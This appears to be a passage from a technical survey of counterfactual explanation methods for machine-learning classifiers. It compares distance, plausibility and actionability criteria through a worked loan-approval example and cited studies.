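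*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* makes this criticism with a similar example. Under one lender's data, an extra $5,000 of income might be equivalent to another year in the same job, while under a competitor's data the figure might be $10,000. The paper calls such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view, because neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that person.

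Leaving the data out doesn't solve the problem, because the unscaled L1 distance depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds instead of thousands, A would have a distance of 50, B would still have 10, and C would have 26. B would again be the closest, even though the applicant and the candidates were the same. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) notes that weighting by the MAD removes this effect. Multiplying a feature by a constant multiplies its MAD by the same constant, so the constant cancels out.

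*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) still uses the MAD-scaled distance, applying it to counterfactuals that language models give for their own predictions. The study also tries other measures, including one that compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. Under that measure, closeness depends on the model that produced the embeddings.

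Ustun and colleagues use more of the data than the MAD does. They measure a change by how far it moves a person through the population's percentiles. If Q(k) gives the proportion of people at or below a value of feature k, their maximum percentile shift is:

cost = largest value, over the features k, of |Q(k)(e(k)) − Q(k)(x(k))|

Suppose that incomes of 40, 46 and 50 are at the 37th, 53rd and 63rd percentiles, and that debts of 15, 18 and 20 are at the 16th, 50th and 75th. The percentile shift is then 0.59 for A and 0.26 for B. C changes income by 16 percentiles and debt by 25, and only the larger change counts, so its shift is 0.25, slightly less than B's. Of the three original candidates, A is therefore the closest under plain L1, B under the MAD-scaled distance and C under the percentile shift.

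Their second measure adds up the logarithm of (1 − new percentile)/(1 − old percentile) for each feature, so a change counts as harder for someone who already ranks high. The absolute value of this logarithm is about 0.11 for a move from the 50th percentile to the 55th, and about 0.69 for a move from the 90th to the 95th. By default, both measures treat a shift of one percentile as equally difficult for every feature, though an expert can adjust this.

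Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, use the underlying data distribution to define closeness. They treat the instance and its counterfactual as a pair drawn jointly from that distribution and derive the distance from this assumption. The distance can therefore reflect how features depend on one another, which scaling each feature separately can't do.

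### Does every method need a dataset?

The 2022 survey that sorted methods by search strategy defines a counterfactual explainer as a function of the classifier, the instance and a set of known instances, and states that explainers always require this reference set. If that were right, no method could work from general criteria alone.

This rule holds for many methods, but not all. Growing Spheres is one exception. Another is the genetic algorithm in *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019), which requires only the classifier and the instance. It generates random points with a different prediction, then repeatedly selects, alters and recombines those closest to the instance. Amgoud and Cooper also define an explainer that uses no dataset and answers a query consisting of the classification problem, the classifier and the instance.

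However, closeness in CERTIFAI can also change with the data available. Sharma and colleagues scale the distance when they have training data, and note that they cannot scale by the MAD without it. The same algorithm could therefore return A to an adviser who has no records and B to the bank, which has them.

Some distance functions can be computed without a dataset. The R package *counterfactuals* (2023) lets users supply their own distance function, which must accept two sets of cases and a dataset. The package's documentation gives L0 as an example and runs it with an empty dataset, since counting the features that differ requires no scale. In this sense, sparsity is a better example of a general criterion than closeness. It still depends on how the bank defines its features, because splitting income into salary and bonuses could turn one change into two.

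### Can the general class be defended?

The best defence of the table is that closeness concerns the instance even when its scale comes from data. In the MAD-scaled distance, the bank's records supply only two scaling numbers, 10 and 2. An adviser who had those numbers could calculate the distance without seeing any customer's record. The distance from the applicant to an identical profile is also always zero, whatever the records contain, whereas the density around that profile depends entirely on how many customers resemble the applicant.

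This difference justifies keeping closeness and density apart, but it changes what the table classifies. The last column lists what each criterion depends on, and a reader choosing a method would take it as a list of required inputs. Under the defence just given, the classes instead reflect what each criterion is about, and a "general" method may still need a dataset. The defence is weaker for percentile costs, which need the full distribution of each feature, and weaker still for Williams and colleagues' distance, which comes from the joint distribution of all features.

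Closeness is also hard to classify when criteria are sorted by purpose. Laugel and colleagues say that small changes are desirable because they require less effort from the user. If reducing effort is the purpose, closeness looks like a user-context criterion, since the same change can be easy for one person and hard for another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* suggests measuring closeness by the money, time or effort a change would take, rather than on statistical scales.

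Karimi and colleagues explain that distance differs from effort because distance is usually symmetric. Going from a balance of £1,000 to £500 is the same distance as going from £500 to £1,000, but spending £500 is easier than saving it. A distance can show how much a candidate differs from the instance, but it measures effort only if someone has chosen the scale with the person's circumstances in mind.

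The source of the scale matters more for comparing methods than whether a method claims to minimise distance. Closeness depends only on the instance and the candidate once someone has set the units and weights. These may come from a dataset, an expert, the applicant or the format of the bank's database, and as the loan example shows, they can determine which candidate is closest.

### Criteria that depend on the model

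The table's list of dependencies doesn't include the classifier f, which Laugel and colleagues use earlier to exclude candidates that don't change the prediction. However, some criteria require more information about the model than whether a candidate changes its prediction.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) requires the classifier to respond strongly to the change and warns against searches that exploit small local quirks in the model. A candidate that works only because of such a quirk is weak evidence of how the model generally behaves. Comparing the candidate with the instance, the dataset or the user's circumstances would not reveal that it depends on a quirk.

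A similar problem arises when a model's output doesn't consistently rise or fall as an input increases. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes a hypothetical credit model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. An applicant who is told to reach four years and reapplies a little late could be refused again. The suggested counterfactual might be close, realistic and achievable, but its weakness is visible only in the model's predictions for nearby inputs.

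Robustness to model change depends on models that don't exist yet. Jiang and colleagues define it as requiring a candidate to keep its prediction whenever the model changes by a sufficiently small amount. A common measure, validity after retraining, is the percentage of counterfactuals that still get the desired prediction after the model is updated. Researchers may retrain on shifted data, on a different part of the original data or from a different random starting point. A stricter measure requires the candidate to get the desired prediction from every model whose parameters lie within a fixed distance of the current ones.

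Which candidate is more robust can depend on which future models are considered. If the bank updates its rule so that debt counts 2.2 times and the threshold is 6.5, candidate A scores 40 − 33 = 7 and passes, while B scores 50 − 44 = 6 and fails. If debt instead counts 1.8 times and the threshold is 13.5, A scores 13 and fails, while B scores 14 and passes.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) also concludes that the robustness scores of published methods are not comparable, because the studies behind them considered different kinds of model change. It finds that guarantees for small parameter changes are weak evidence of robustness to retraining. It recommends reporting coverage, the share of instances for which a method finds an explanation, along with distance. Otherwise a method could look robust because it finds explanations only for easy instances or recommends very large changes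 to the input.

Adding robustness to the table would therefore require another input, a set of possible future models. A lender could also address the problem outside the explanation method. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to grant the loan even if its model had changed.

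### The provider's interests

Laugel and colleagues deliberately exclude constraints that the provider of an explanation may want to impose, such as limits on the information an explanation leaks and robustness to manipulation. This fits their focus on how easily a recipient can understand and use an explanation, but these constraints can affect which candidate a bank is willing to offer.

In the loan example, a single explanation can reveal the bank's entire rule. Suppose the applicant knows that the rule is linear and that the bank returns the nearest approved point in Euclidean distance. The bank returns D, which raises income by 2 to 42 and lowers debt by 4 to 16. The change to the nearest point always follows the direction of the model's weights, so debt must count twice as much as income, and in the opposite direction. D is exactly on the threshold, so the threshold is 42 − 2 × 16 =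 10, and the bank approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt is at least 10.

Candidate A alone would reveal less, but A and B together would reveal just as much, because two points determine a line. Giving the applicant a wider choice of alternatives may therefore also make the model easier to copy.

Real models are more complicated, but the risk remains. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows, both in theory and in experiments, that optimal counterfactuals can be used to copy decision trees and tree ensembles efficiently. Ustun and colleagues mention an attempt to reconstruct the German Schufa credit score by crowdsourcing. They suggest that providers could calculate a lower bound on how many recommended actions someone would need to reconstruct a model. A criterion for leakage would thus need to depend on the model and the explanations already given out, as well as the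 new candidate.

*Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) distinguishes an institution's privacy concerns, such as exposing its training data or model, from those of an applicant who wants advice without revealing their details. It proposes ways for the applicant to retrieve the closest counterfactual from the institution's database without disclosing their features, while limiting what the applicant learns about the rest of the database.

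Manipulation fits less well under the provider's interests, because the provider may be the manipulator, and applicants and auditors are the ones who need a robust explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) examines methods that search for a counterfactual by gradually improving a candidate, so their results can depend heavily on the starting point. It shows that a model's owner can train the model to appear fair to an auditor, with recourse similarly difficult for two groups. A slight change to the input then leads the search to much easier recourse for one group.

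### Rules from outside the data

Some requirements depend only on how a feature is defined, and checking them takes no dataset or user information. In the law-school experiment, Wachter and colleagues' first search returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0 for race, which the dataset recorded only as 0 or 1. Knowing that race must be 0 or 1 is enough to exclude these values.

Buliga and colleagues give a more complex example, in which an estate agency uses a model to predict whether a rental negotiation will succeed. The instance is a sequence of steps, including an application, checks and phone calls, and the model predicts failure. The agency has two rules. An automatic check must take place, and any manual check must come after it. The agency must also use the same means of communication throughout a negotiation.

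Three of five proposed counterfactuals break these rules. One puts the manual check first, another combines phone calls with a text message, and the third combines phone calls with an email. All five use activities that occur in the agency's process. Each faulty sequence differs from a permitted one by only a few steps, so a measure of similarity to past cases might not reject it.

Buliga and colleagues instead write the rules in a formal logic for sequences and convert them into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the steps in order and tracks whether the sequence obeys the rules. They use the automaton to restrict the changes a genetic algorithm can make, so the algorithm produces only sequences that obey the rules.

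A bank could try to infer such rules from its records, but a pattern without exceptions isn't necessarily a rule. Perhaps no past customer received an email after a phone call only because nobody asked for one. The agency's staff would know whether a rule prevented it. The place of causality in the table raises a similar question, since causal relations between features are facts about the world even when they affect what a particular user can do.

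## How do criteria based on data measure realism?

The nearest valid candidate may lie where nobody has observed any data. In the loan example, A is the closest candidate by plain L1 distance, but that distance takes no account of whether any real customer has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Suppose the bank's records show two approved applicants, one with an income of 46 and a debt of 17, and the other with an income of 55 and a debt of 21. A simple way to use these data is to measure the L1 distance from each candidate to the nearest approved applicant:

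| Candidate | Income | Debt | Distance to the instance | Distance to the nearest approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 46 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 42 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

By this criterion C is the best candidate, although A and D require smaller changes.

Counterfactuals far from the data can be unreliable as well as unrealistic. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary, and all four loan candidates lie exactly on the boundary. An applicant who changed their profile to match a candidate in a sparse region might get the loan and then default, because the bank had little evidence about people with that profile.

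Realism also depends on which data the candidate is compared with. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, describe a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor area pushes the prediction above that threshold. The altered house is still fairly typical of houses in general, since only one feature has changed, but it is not typical of houses worth more than £500,000.

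Karimi and colleagues divide plausibility constraints into three kinds. Domain consistency keeps each feature within its allowed values. Density consistency keeps the candidate in a region that is likely given the data. Prototype consistency requires the candidate to be a real case from the dataset or close to a typical one.

### Feature ranges

A range check is the simplest form of domain consistency:

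min(k) ≤ e(k) ≤ max(k) for every feature k

The limits can come from a feature's definition, which for debt rules out negative values, or from the data. Limits from the data depend heavily on the sample. The two approved applicants have debts of 17 and 21, so limits based on them would exclude A, even though a debt of 15 is possible. Limits based on all the bank's customers would probably admit all four candidates.

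Because the check treats each feature separately, it can't detect unrealistic combinations such as the 19-year-old with a doctorate.

### Density estimates

Density measures consider all the features together. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add a minimum density to the usual search for the closest candidate:

minimise d(x, e) over all e, subject to f(e) = y′ and p(e, y′) ≥ δ

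Here p(e, y′) is the density of cases of the desired class at e, and δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. Nobody knows the true density, so a method has to estimate it. A kernel density estimator places a small bump on every data point and adds them up. A Gaussian mixture model uses a few larger, bell-shaped components.

Both produce a surface with many peaks, which makes the search difficult. Artelt and Hammer therefore replace the mixture at each point with its largest single component. This approximation never exceeds the full mixture, so any candidate that reaches the threshold under it also reaches the threshold under the mixture. Each component has an ellipse-shaped region of acceptable points. Their method solves the problem once for each region and keeps the closest result.

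The constraint was tested on five datasets with two types of classifier, with δ set to the median density of the training data in the desired class. The median log-density of the counterfactuals rose in all ten comparisons, but by very different amounts. With softmax regression, a linear classifier, it rose from −34.55 to −0.75 on a dataset of iris flowers, but only from −39.51 to −38.12 on one of house prices. The counterfactuals also moved further from the instance in all ten comparisons.

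On handwritten digits, most of the unconstrained counterfactuals looked like adversarial examples, with the original digit still recognisable, while most of the constrained ones looked like the requested digit. Artelt and Hammer say that looking at a few samples does not replace a proper user study.

They also prove a limit on what such explanations can reveal about a model. If a classifier is never wrong, the condition f(e) = y′ is redundant, and the nearest plausible counterfactual depends only on the data. The same holds for an imperfect classifier if it correctly classifies the instance and the nearest sufficiently dense point of every other class.

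In the loan example, suppose a profile counts as plausible only if an approved applicant lies within an L1 distance of 1. The nearest plausible profiles are then C and the points on the line from C to an income of 45 and a debt of 17, all at a distance of 8 from the instance. The bank's rule approves every profile within a distance of 1 of either record, so the rule does not affect which profiles are chosen. The explanation would be the same if the bank ignored debt and required only an income of 45, even though all these profiles lower the debt by at least 2. The explanation gives the applicant a realistic target, but it could mislead anyone trying to learn how the bank decides.

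Artelt and Hammer's results fit the theorem on some datasets. On the iris data, the constrained counterfactuals had a median distance of 4.06 from the instance under both types of classifier. On the wine data, the distances were 49.59 and 66.92, which suggests that the two classifiers differed in the regions that mattered.

Density is hard to estimate when there are many features, and Artelt and Hammer left that case for later work. The *CEL* benchmark estimates density with a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that can model complicated distributions and compute the density at any point. *CEL* scores each candidate by its log-likelihood under this model. The network requires continuous inputs, so *CEL* first converts categorical features such as occupation into continuous values.

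*CEL* fits a separate density for each class, using the classifier's predictions as labels, so the classifier's errors affect what counts as realistic. If the bank's model wrongly approves a group of customers, their profiles help define what a plausible approved customer looks like.

### Nearest neighbours

Measuring a candidate's distance to real cases requires no density model. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, average the L1 distance from a candidate to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. They call this measure "closeness", though it is the distance to the training data and not to the instance being explained. *CONFEX* (2025) averages the distance to the nearest 10% of points in the target class.

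These two measures can disagree because only the second considers class. Suppose the bank's records also include a refused customer with an income of 40 and a debt of 16, whose score is 8. Among all customers, A is now 1 away from its nearest neighbour, the same as C. Among approved customers, A is still 8 away. This is the same problem as with the extra bedrooms, since A resembles real people who did not get the loan.

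A trust score, which Liedeker and colleagues also compute, compares the classes directly:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

They average over three neighbours in each class. With one neighbour, A scores 1/8 and C scores 8/1. Another of their measures, the oracle score, multiplies the classifier's probability for the desired class by the probability from a second, independently trained model. If the bank's model gives a candidate a probability of 0.9 and the second model gives it 0.3, the score is 0.27. The score can expose a candidate that reaches the desired class only because of a quirk in one model, but two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake where data are missing.

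Neighbour distances also have the same scale problems as closeness. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that all its evaluation measures except validity and sparsity rely on a distance function, and that implementations usually default to a generic one. It recommends relying more on uncertainty estimates instead.

### The local outlier factor

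The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for the fact that some regions are naturally sparser than others. A bank has few very rich customers, so even a typical one may be far from the next. LOF compares the density around a candidate with the density around its neighbours, in three steps:

- The reachability distance from e to a neighbour z is the larger of two distances: from e to z, and from z to its own kth nearest neighbour.
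- The local reachability density, lrd(e), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from e to its k nearest neighbours.
- LOF(e) is the average of lrd(z) / lrd(e) over those neighbours.

An LOF score near 1 means the candidate lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings, and a score well above 1 indicates an outlier. For a candidate outside a cluster, the score is roughly its typical distance from its neighbours divided by the typical distance between them. A candidate 5 away from customers who are 5 apart therefore scores about 1, while a candidate 2 away from customers who are 0.5 apart scores about 4, so LOF does not show which candidate is closer to real data.

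Because the scale is relative, a simple fix for an outlier can also fail. *DCFO* (2025), which generates counterfactuals for points that LOF labels as outliers, notes that moving an outlier to the nearest normal point does not guarantee that LOF will label it normal.

Published LOF results are hard to compare because papers report different quantities under the same name. *ElliCE* (2026) treats raw scores near 1 as plausible. *CONFEX* labels plausible candidates +1 and implausible ones −1, which doesn't show how plausible each candidate is. *ACE* (2025) uses software that returns negative scores, and it rejects candidates that score at or below a threshold, typically −1.5. A value of −1 would therefore count as implausible in *CONFEX* but acceptable in *ACE*.

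The reference data may differ too. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses LOF both to train its generator and to evaluate its results. It applies LOF to a compressed representation of the data, because density-based techniques work better with fewer dimensions. But its definition takes a candidate's neighbours from the generated counterfactuals. Taken literally, this would give a score near 1 to unrealistic candidates that happened to be clustered evenly.

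### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds inputs like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as a measure of realism:

reconstruction error = ‖e − AE(e)‖²

An autoencoder can handle images, for which distances between individual pixels mean little, but training a good one takes a lot of data. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) still uses reconstruction error to measure plausibility, with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to clean up corrupted inputs.

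An autoencoder trained on all classes can't tell whether a candidate resembles the right one. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a search altered an image of a 5 until the classifier read it as a 3. To a person it still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder rebuilt it as a clear 5. They therefore proposed two measures that use an additional autoencoder for each class. In these formulas, AE(new) has learned only from the counterfactual's class, AE(old) only from the original class, and AE(all) from every class:

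IM1 = ‖e − AE(new)(e)‖² / ‖e − AE(old)(e)‖²

IM2 = ‖AE(new)(e) − AE(all)(e)‖² / ‖e‖₁

Both denominators also include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Lower values are better. The supposed 3 had an IM1 of 1.81, while a more convincing counterfactual, a 6 made from the same 5, had an IM1 of 1.04.

Van Looveren and Klaise also changed the search itself. Their method finds the cases of each class nearest to the instance in the autoencoder's compressed representation, averages them to form a prototype, and pulls the candidate towards the nearest prototype of another class. This is an example of prototype consistency. They generated 1,500 counterfactuals with each version of the search on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

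| Terms added to the basic search | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Reconstruction error | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Prototype | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Both | 1.21 | 1.26 |

The prototype improved both measures more than the reconstruction error did, and using the two together gave slightly worse results on both measures than the prototype alone. On a breast cancer dataset, the prototype reduced IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, although the test used only 19 instances.

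IM1 is a ratio of two autoencoders' reconstruction errors, so an unrealistic image can get a good (low) score even when both errors are large. If the errors are 1 and 1.5 on a clear image, IM1 is about 0.67. If they are 10 and 20 on an image that neither autoencoder can reconstruct, IM1 is 0.5, which is a better score. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows two cases in which the less realistic image had a much lower IM1. IM2 ranked the images correctly in both cases.

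IM2 has a different weakness, because its numerator measures the difference between two reconstructions, not between either reconstruction and the candidate. If both autoencoders turn a meaningless image into the same digit, IM2 is zero.

### Justification

A candidate's prediction may also be an artifact of training. A complicated classifier can approve candidates in a small region where there are no real approved applicants. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes this to flaws such as overfitting and excessive generalisation.

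Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose that a counterfactual should have a connection to a real case. They call a candidate e justified if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training case without crossing a decision boundary. A computer can't check every point on a path, so they use a chain of small steps:

e = e₀, e₁, …, e_N = a, where d(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) < ε and f(eᵢ) = f(e) for every i

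The final point, a, must be a training case that the model classifies correctly. The candidate and a can be far apart, as long as the model predicts the same class for every point in the chain.

To find out how common unjustified counterfactuals are, they examined the surroundings of each test instance as follows:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case of another class, and draw a ball around the instance that reaches it.
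2. Sample many points in the ball and keep those with that case's predicted class.
3. Group the points that short steps can connect. The group containing the real case is justified.
4. Search further out for real cases that connect to the remaining groups. A group is unjustified if it stops growing without reaching one.

A second experiment used instances for which more than a quarter of the surrounding counterfactuals were unjustified. It tested three methods: Growing Spheres, LORE, and HCLS, which looks for the most confident prediction of another class within a maximum distance. The last three columns show the share of each method's counterfactuals that were justified:

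| Dataset and classifier | Instances with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

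Unjustified regions were common but often small. On the recidivism data, 81% of instances had at least one such region nearby, while on average 26.6% of the surrounding counterfactuals were unjustified. Even on the instances selected for high risk, most of the counterfactuals that the methods generated were justified. The experiments covered only a few low-dimensional, structured datasets, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it would arise in practice.

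Justification is a weak measure of realism when the model is simple. The bank's linear rule creates a single connected region of approvals, so one correctly approved customer justifies every valid candidate, including one with an income of 5,000 and a debt of 20. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals. The chain can also pass through regions without data, since its intermediate points only need to receive the right prediction.

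### Paths through the data

FACE places requirements on the whole path from the instance to the counterfactual. To show why, Poyiadzi and colleagues compare two candidates that both lie in dense regions. One is closer to the instance, but they argue that the other is the better explanation because only it can be reached by a path through dense regions. A low-skilled mortgage applicant, for example, may find it hard to double their salary without first acquiring more skills.

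The earlier FACE example simply assumed values for c, the factor that makes links through sparse regions cost more. In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues calculate it from the density p at the link's midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1:

c = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2)

The example's values of 3 and 1 correspond to densities of about 0.05 and 0.37. FACE can also use the distances between neighbouring cases instead of estimating density.

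*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) writes the cost as an integral of −log p along the line between two cases. Evaluating −log p only at the midpoint approximates this integral but can miss a gap in the data elsewhere on a long line.

The original experiments demonstrated the method but reported no quantitative comparison with others. On artificial two-dimensional data, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with strict settings and gradually relaxed them. In one series, linking each case to two neighbours within a distance of 0.25 produced no counterfactual, four neighbours within 0.35 produced a good one, and ten within 0.80 produced a bad one. They also turned two MNIST images of a 0 into an 8 through a sequence of real images. They left tests on changing, real-world data for future work.

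This sensitivity matters because a user who doesn't already know what a good path looks like has no obvious way to choose the settings. Memory can also be a problem with large datasets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation of FACE whose memory use grew with the square of the number of cases, so the paper sampled only a fraction of the data. Sampling can remove the cases that would have connected a path.

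A dense path also consists of different people, usually recorded at one time. It shows that the intermediate profiles exist, but not that one person can move from each to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues let users delete impossible links, such as those between people of different sexes, and call knowledge of such limits essential. Karimi and colleagues make a similar point about plausibility in general. A doctoral student refused a visa may have plausible counterparts from other countries, but cannot change their place of birth.

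### Do observed values guarantee plausibility?

As noted earlier, the 2022 survey's claim that only endogenous explainers guarantee plausibility is too strong for methods that recombine observed values. In the loan example, such a combination can lie far from the data. Suppose the bank also approved someone with an income of 12 and no debt, whose score is 12. An endogenous method could copy that applicant's debt of 0 and keep the instance's income of 40. The result is valid and both values appear in the records, but it is 23 away from the nearest approved applicant. C is only 1 away, although only an exogenous method could produce it because no record has a debt of 18. An income of 40 with no debt is not absurd, but these records provide little evidence for it.

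Returning a complete record is safer, because someone had that profile unless the record contains an error. However, the survey's definition of plausibility excludes outliers, and a real person can be an outlier. FACE returns only observed cases but still lets the user set a minimum density, which would be unnecessary if every observed case were plausible.

In *ElliCE*'s experiments, its data-supported counterfactuals had LOF scores comparable to those of the baseline methods. PROPLACE, which is designed to optimise plausibility, scored better.

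The survey describes methods that find a real case and then replace its unchangeable features with those of the instance being explained. This makes the advice easier to act on, but the resulting combination of features may never have occurred.

Methods that create new points can also offer a guarantee, as endogenous methods do. Artelt and Hammer's method, for example, uses a density threshold as a strict condition rather than a penalty. Every counterfactual it returns has at least the required density under the fitted mixture model, so the guarantee is only as good as that model's estimate of the data.

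## How do criteria based on the user work?

A counterfactual can match a real customer exactly and still be useless to the applicant. The bank may have approved many people with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, but an applicant whose existing loan forbids early repayment can't reduce their debt to 15. Laugel and colleagues address problems like this with three user-context criteria: actionability, causality and personalisation.

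### Restricting the possible actions

The simplest way to make explanations actionable is to decide in advance which changes to allow. Ustun and colleagues treat an action as a list of changes, one for each feature, and give each feature a set of permitted changes. A feature is immutable if the only permitted change is zero, and conditionally immutable if that restriction applies only at some of its values. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but can't lose one. Together, these sets form the action set A(x), which also excludes meaningless changes, such as going from five credit cards to half a card.

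Suppose the applicant in the loan example could raise income by at most 5 and cut debt by at most 2. The best score the applicant could reach would be 45 − 2 × 18 = 9, so no permitted action would get the loan. The calculation is harder with many features and extra rules, such as "change at most one of these three". Ustun and colleagues give each feature a grid of possible values and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that there was none. If a search that can't prove this finds no action, it may have missed one.

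A lender can therefore check a model before using it. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data from 30,000 credit-card customers, with different penalties for using many features. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but a strong penalty left some people with no feasible action and nearly doubled the median shift required of the rest, from 20 percentiles to 39. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which someone who has defaulted can't change. A lender could replace it with a feature for recent defaults.

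In another experiment, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data. The median cost for young adults was then 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the training data included them. The permitted actions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the model.

These results depend on sensible limits on the changes the action set allows. If it lets anyone raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million, almost everyone appears to have recourse.

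### Features that change indirectly

The action set treats a feature that a person can't act on as fixed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that this is correct only if features don't affect one another. They distinguish three kinds:

- Actionable features, such as a bank balance, which a person can change directly.
- Mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, which change only as a result of something else, such as regular repayments.
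- Immutable features, such as race.

Treating a credit score as immutable would hide some of the benefit of paying bills on time, while treating it as actionable would produce advice such as "raise your credit score by 50 points" without telling the person how to do it.

Changes to an actionable feature may also be subject to conditions. Some depend on the feature's current value. Age, for example, can only increase. Others are prerequisites involving other features. In one example from Karimi and colleagues, a person on a temporary visa can't apply for credit. In another, a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. Because the surgery depends on the result of an earlier action, this condition also restricts the order of actions.

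### Facts about everyone and facts about one person

A designer can program in the rule that age can only increase without knowing anything about a particular applicant. The rule that this applicant can't repay early requires information about the applicant, because someone else with the same income and debt may be able to. Since the action set A(x) is a function of the recorded features, two people with the same record get the same action set unless someone adds the missing fact.

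The choice of explanation can depend on that fact. If the applicant can't reduce the debt, candidates A, C and D are impossible, and only B remains. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* mentions other circumstances that datasets usually omit, such as caring responsibilities, access to transport and the jobs available locally.

In their table, Laugel and colleagues make all actionability depend on U, the information about the user, but only facts that differ between users require it. A method that only forbids changes to age and race can satisfy a weak form of actionability without consulting the user. A reader who is told that a method "supports actionability" therefore learns little about whether its advice suits a particular person.

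### Computing the effects of an action

Even a permitted change may have side effects. The structural causal models introduced earlier can predict them. Each feature's equation includes its causes and an unobserved term, which stands for everything else that affects it. For the earlier applicant, who puts a third of any extra income towards debt, the equation is

debt = u − income/3

where u covers influences such as past borrowing. *Algorithmic Recourse* uses three steps from Judea Pearl's work to calculate what happens if this applicant raises their income to 46:

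1. Abduction: work out the unobserved term from the applicant's current data. Since 20 = u − 40/3, u is 33⅓.
2. Action: replace the equation for income with the new value, 46.
3. Prediction: recalculate the features that depend on income. Debt becomes 33⅓ − 46/3 = 18.

This gives candidate C, as before. The first step makes the prediction specific to this applicant, because someone with the same income but more debt would have a larger u.

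Side effects can also cancel the benefit of an action. Suppose a better-paid job requires a car, so each extra unit of income adds half a unit of debt. Following candidate B's advice to raise income by 10 would then increase the debt to 25, for a score of 50 − 50 = 0. No pay rise of any size would help, because each extra unit of income adds 1 to the score and the debt that comes with it subtracts 1. Karimi and colleagues describe a similar problem in farming. A model might recommend moving a rice paddy uphill, but a rise of 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, which could cancel the expected gain in yield.

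The prediction also depends on how an action interacts with existing causes. A hard intervention fixes a feature at a new value and cuts it off from its usual causes. A soft, or additive, intervention adds to the feature while its usual causes still affect it. Suppose the applicant raises income by 3 and also pays 3 off the debt by selling a bicycle. Under a hard intervention, the debt is 17 and the score is 43 − 34 = 9, so the bank refuses. Under a soft one, the applicant still puts a third of the extra income towards the debt, so the debt is 16, the score is 11, and the bank approves. Karimi and colleagues say that someone has to choose the type of intervention for each feature, based on what the feature means, before the search begins.

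### Contrastive explanations and consequential recommendations

The distinction between contrastive explanations and consequential recommendations, introduced earlier, comes down to what a method searches for. A contrastive explanation comes from a search over profiles. For a consequential recommendation, the survey by Karimi and colleagues defines a search over actions:

minimise cost(a; x) over actions a in A(x), subject to f(e) ≠ f(x)

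Here e is the profile that results from taking action a. Ustun and colleagues used x + a instead of e, which leaves out side effects.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* compares this to a mountaineer looking for shelter. The refuge that is nearest in a straight line may lie across a ravine, and a map may show that another is quicker to reach.

*Algorithmic Recourse* gives an example in which the nearest counterfactual is not the easiest to reach. A person has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual raises the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The resulting profile is further from the original, but the raise is only about half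 as large as the $5,000 balance increase when each is divided by its feature's range. This comparison assumes that the additional saving takes no effort, which is reasonable only if the person already has a habit of saving.

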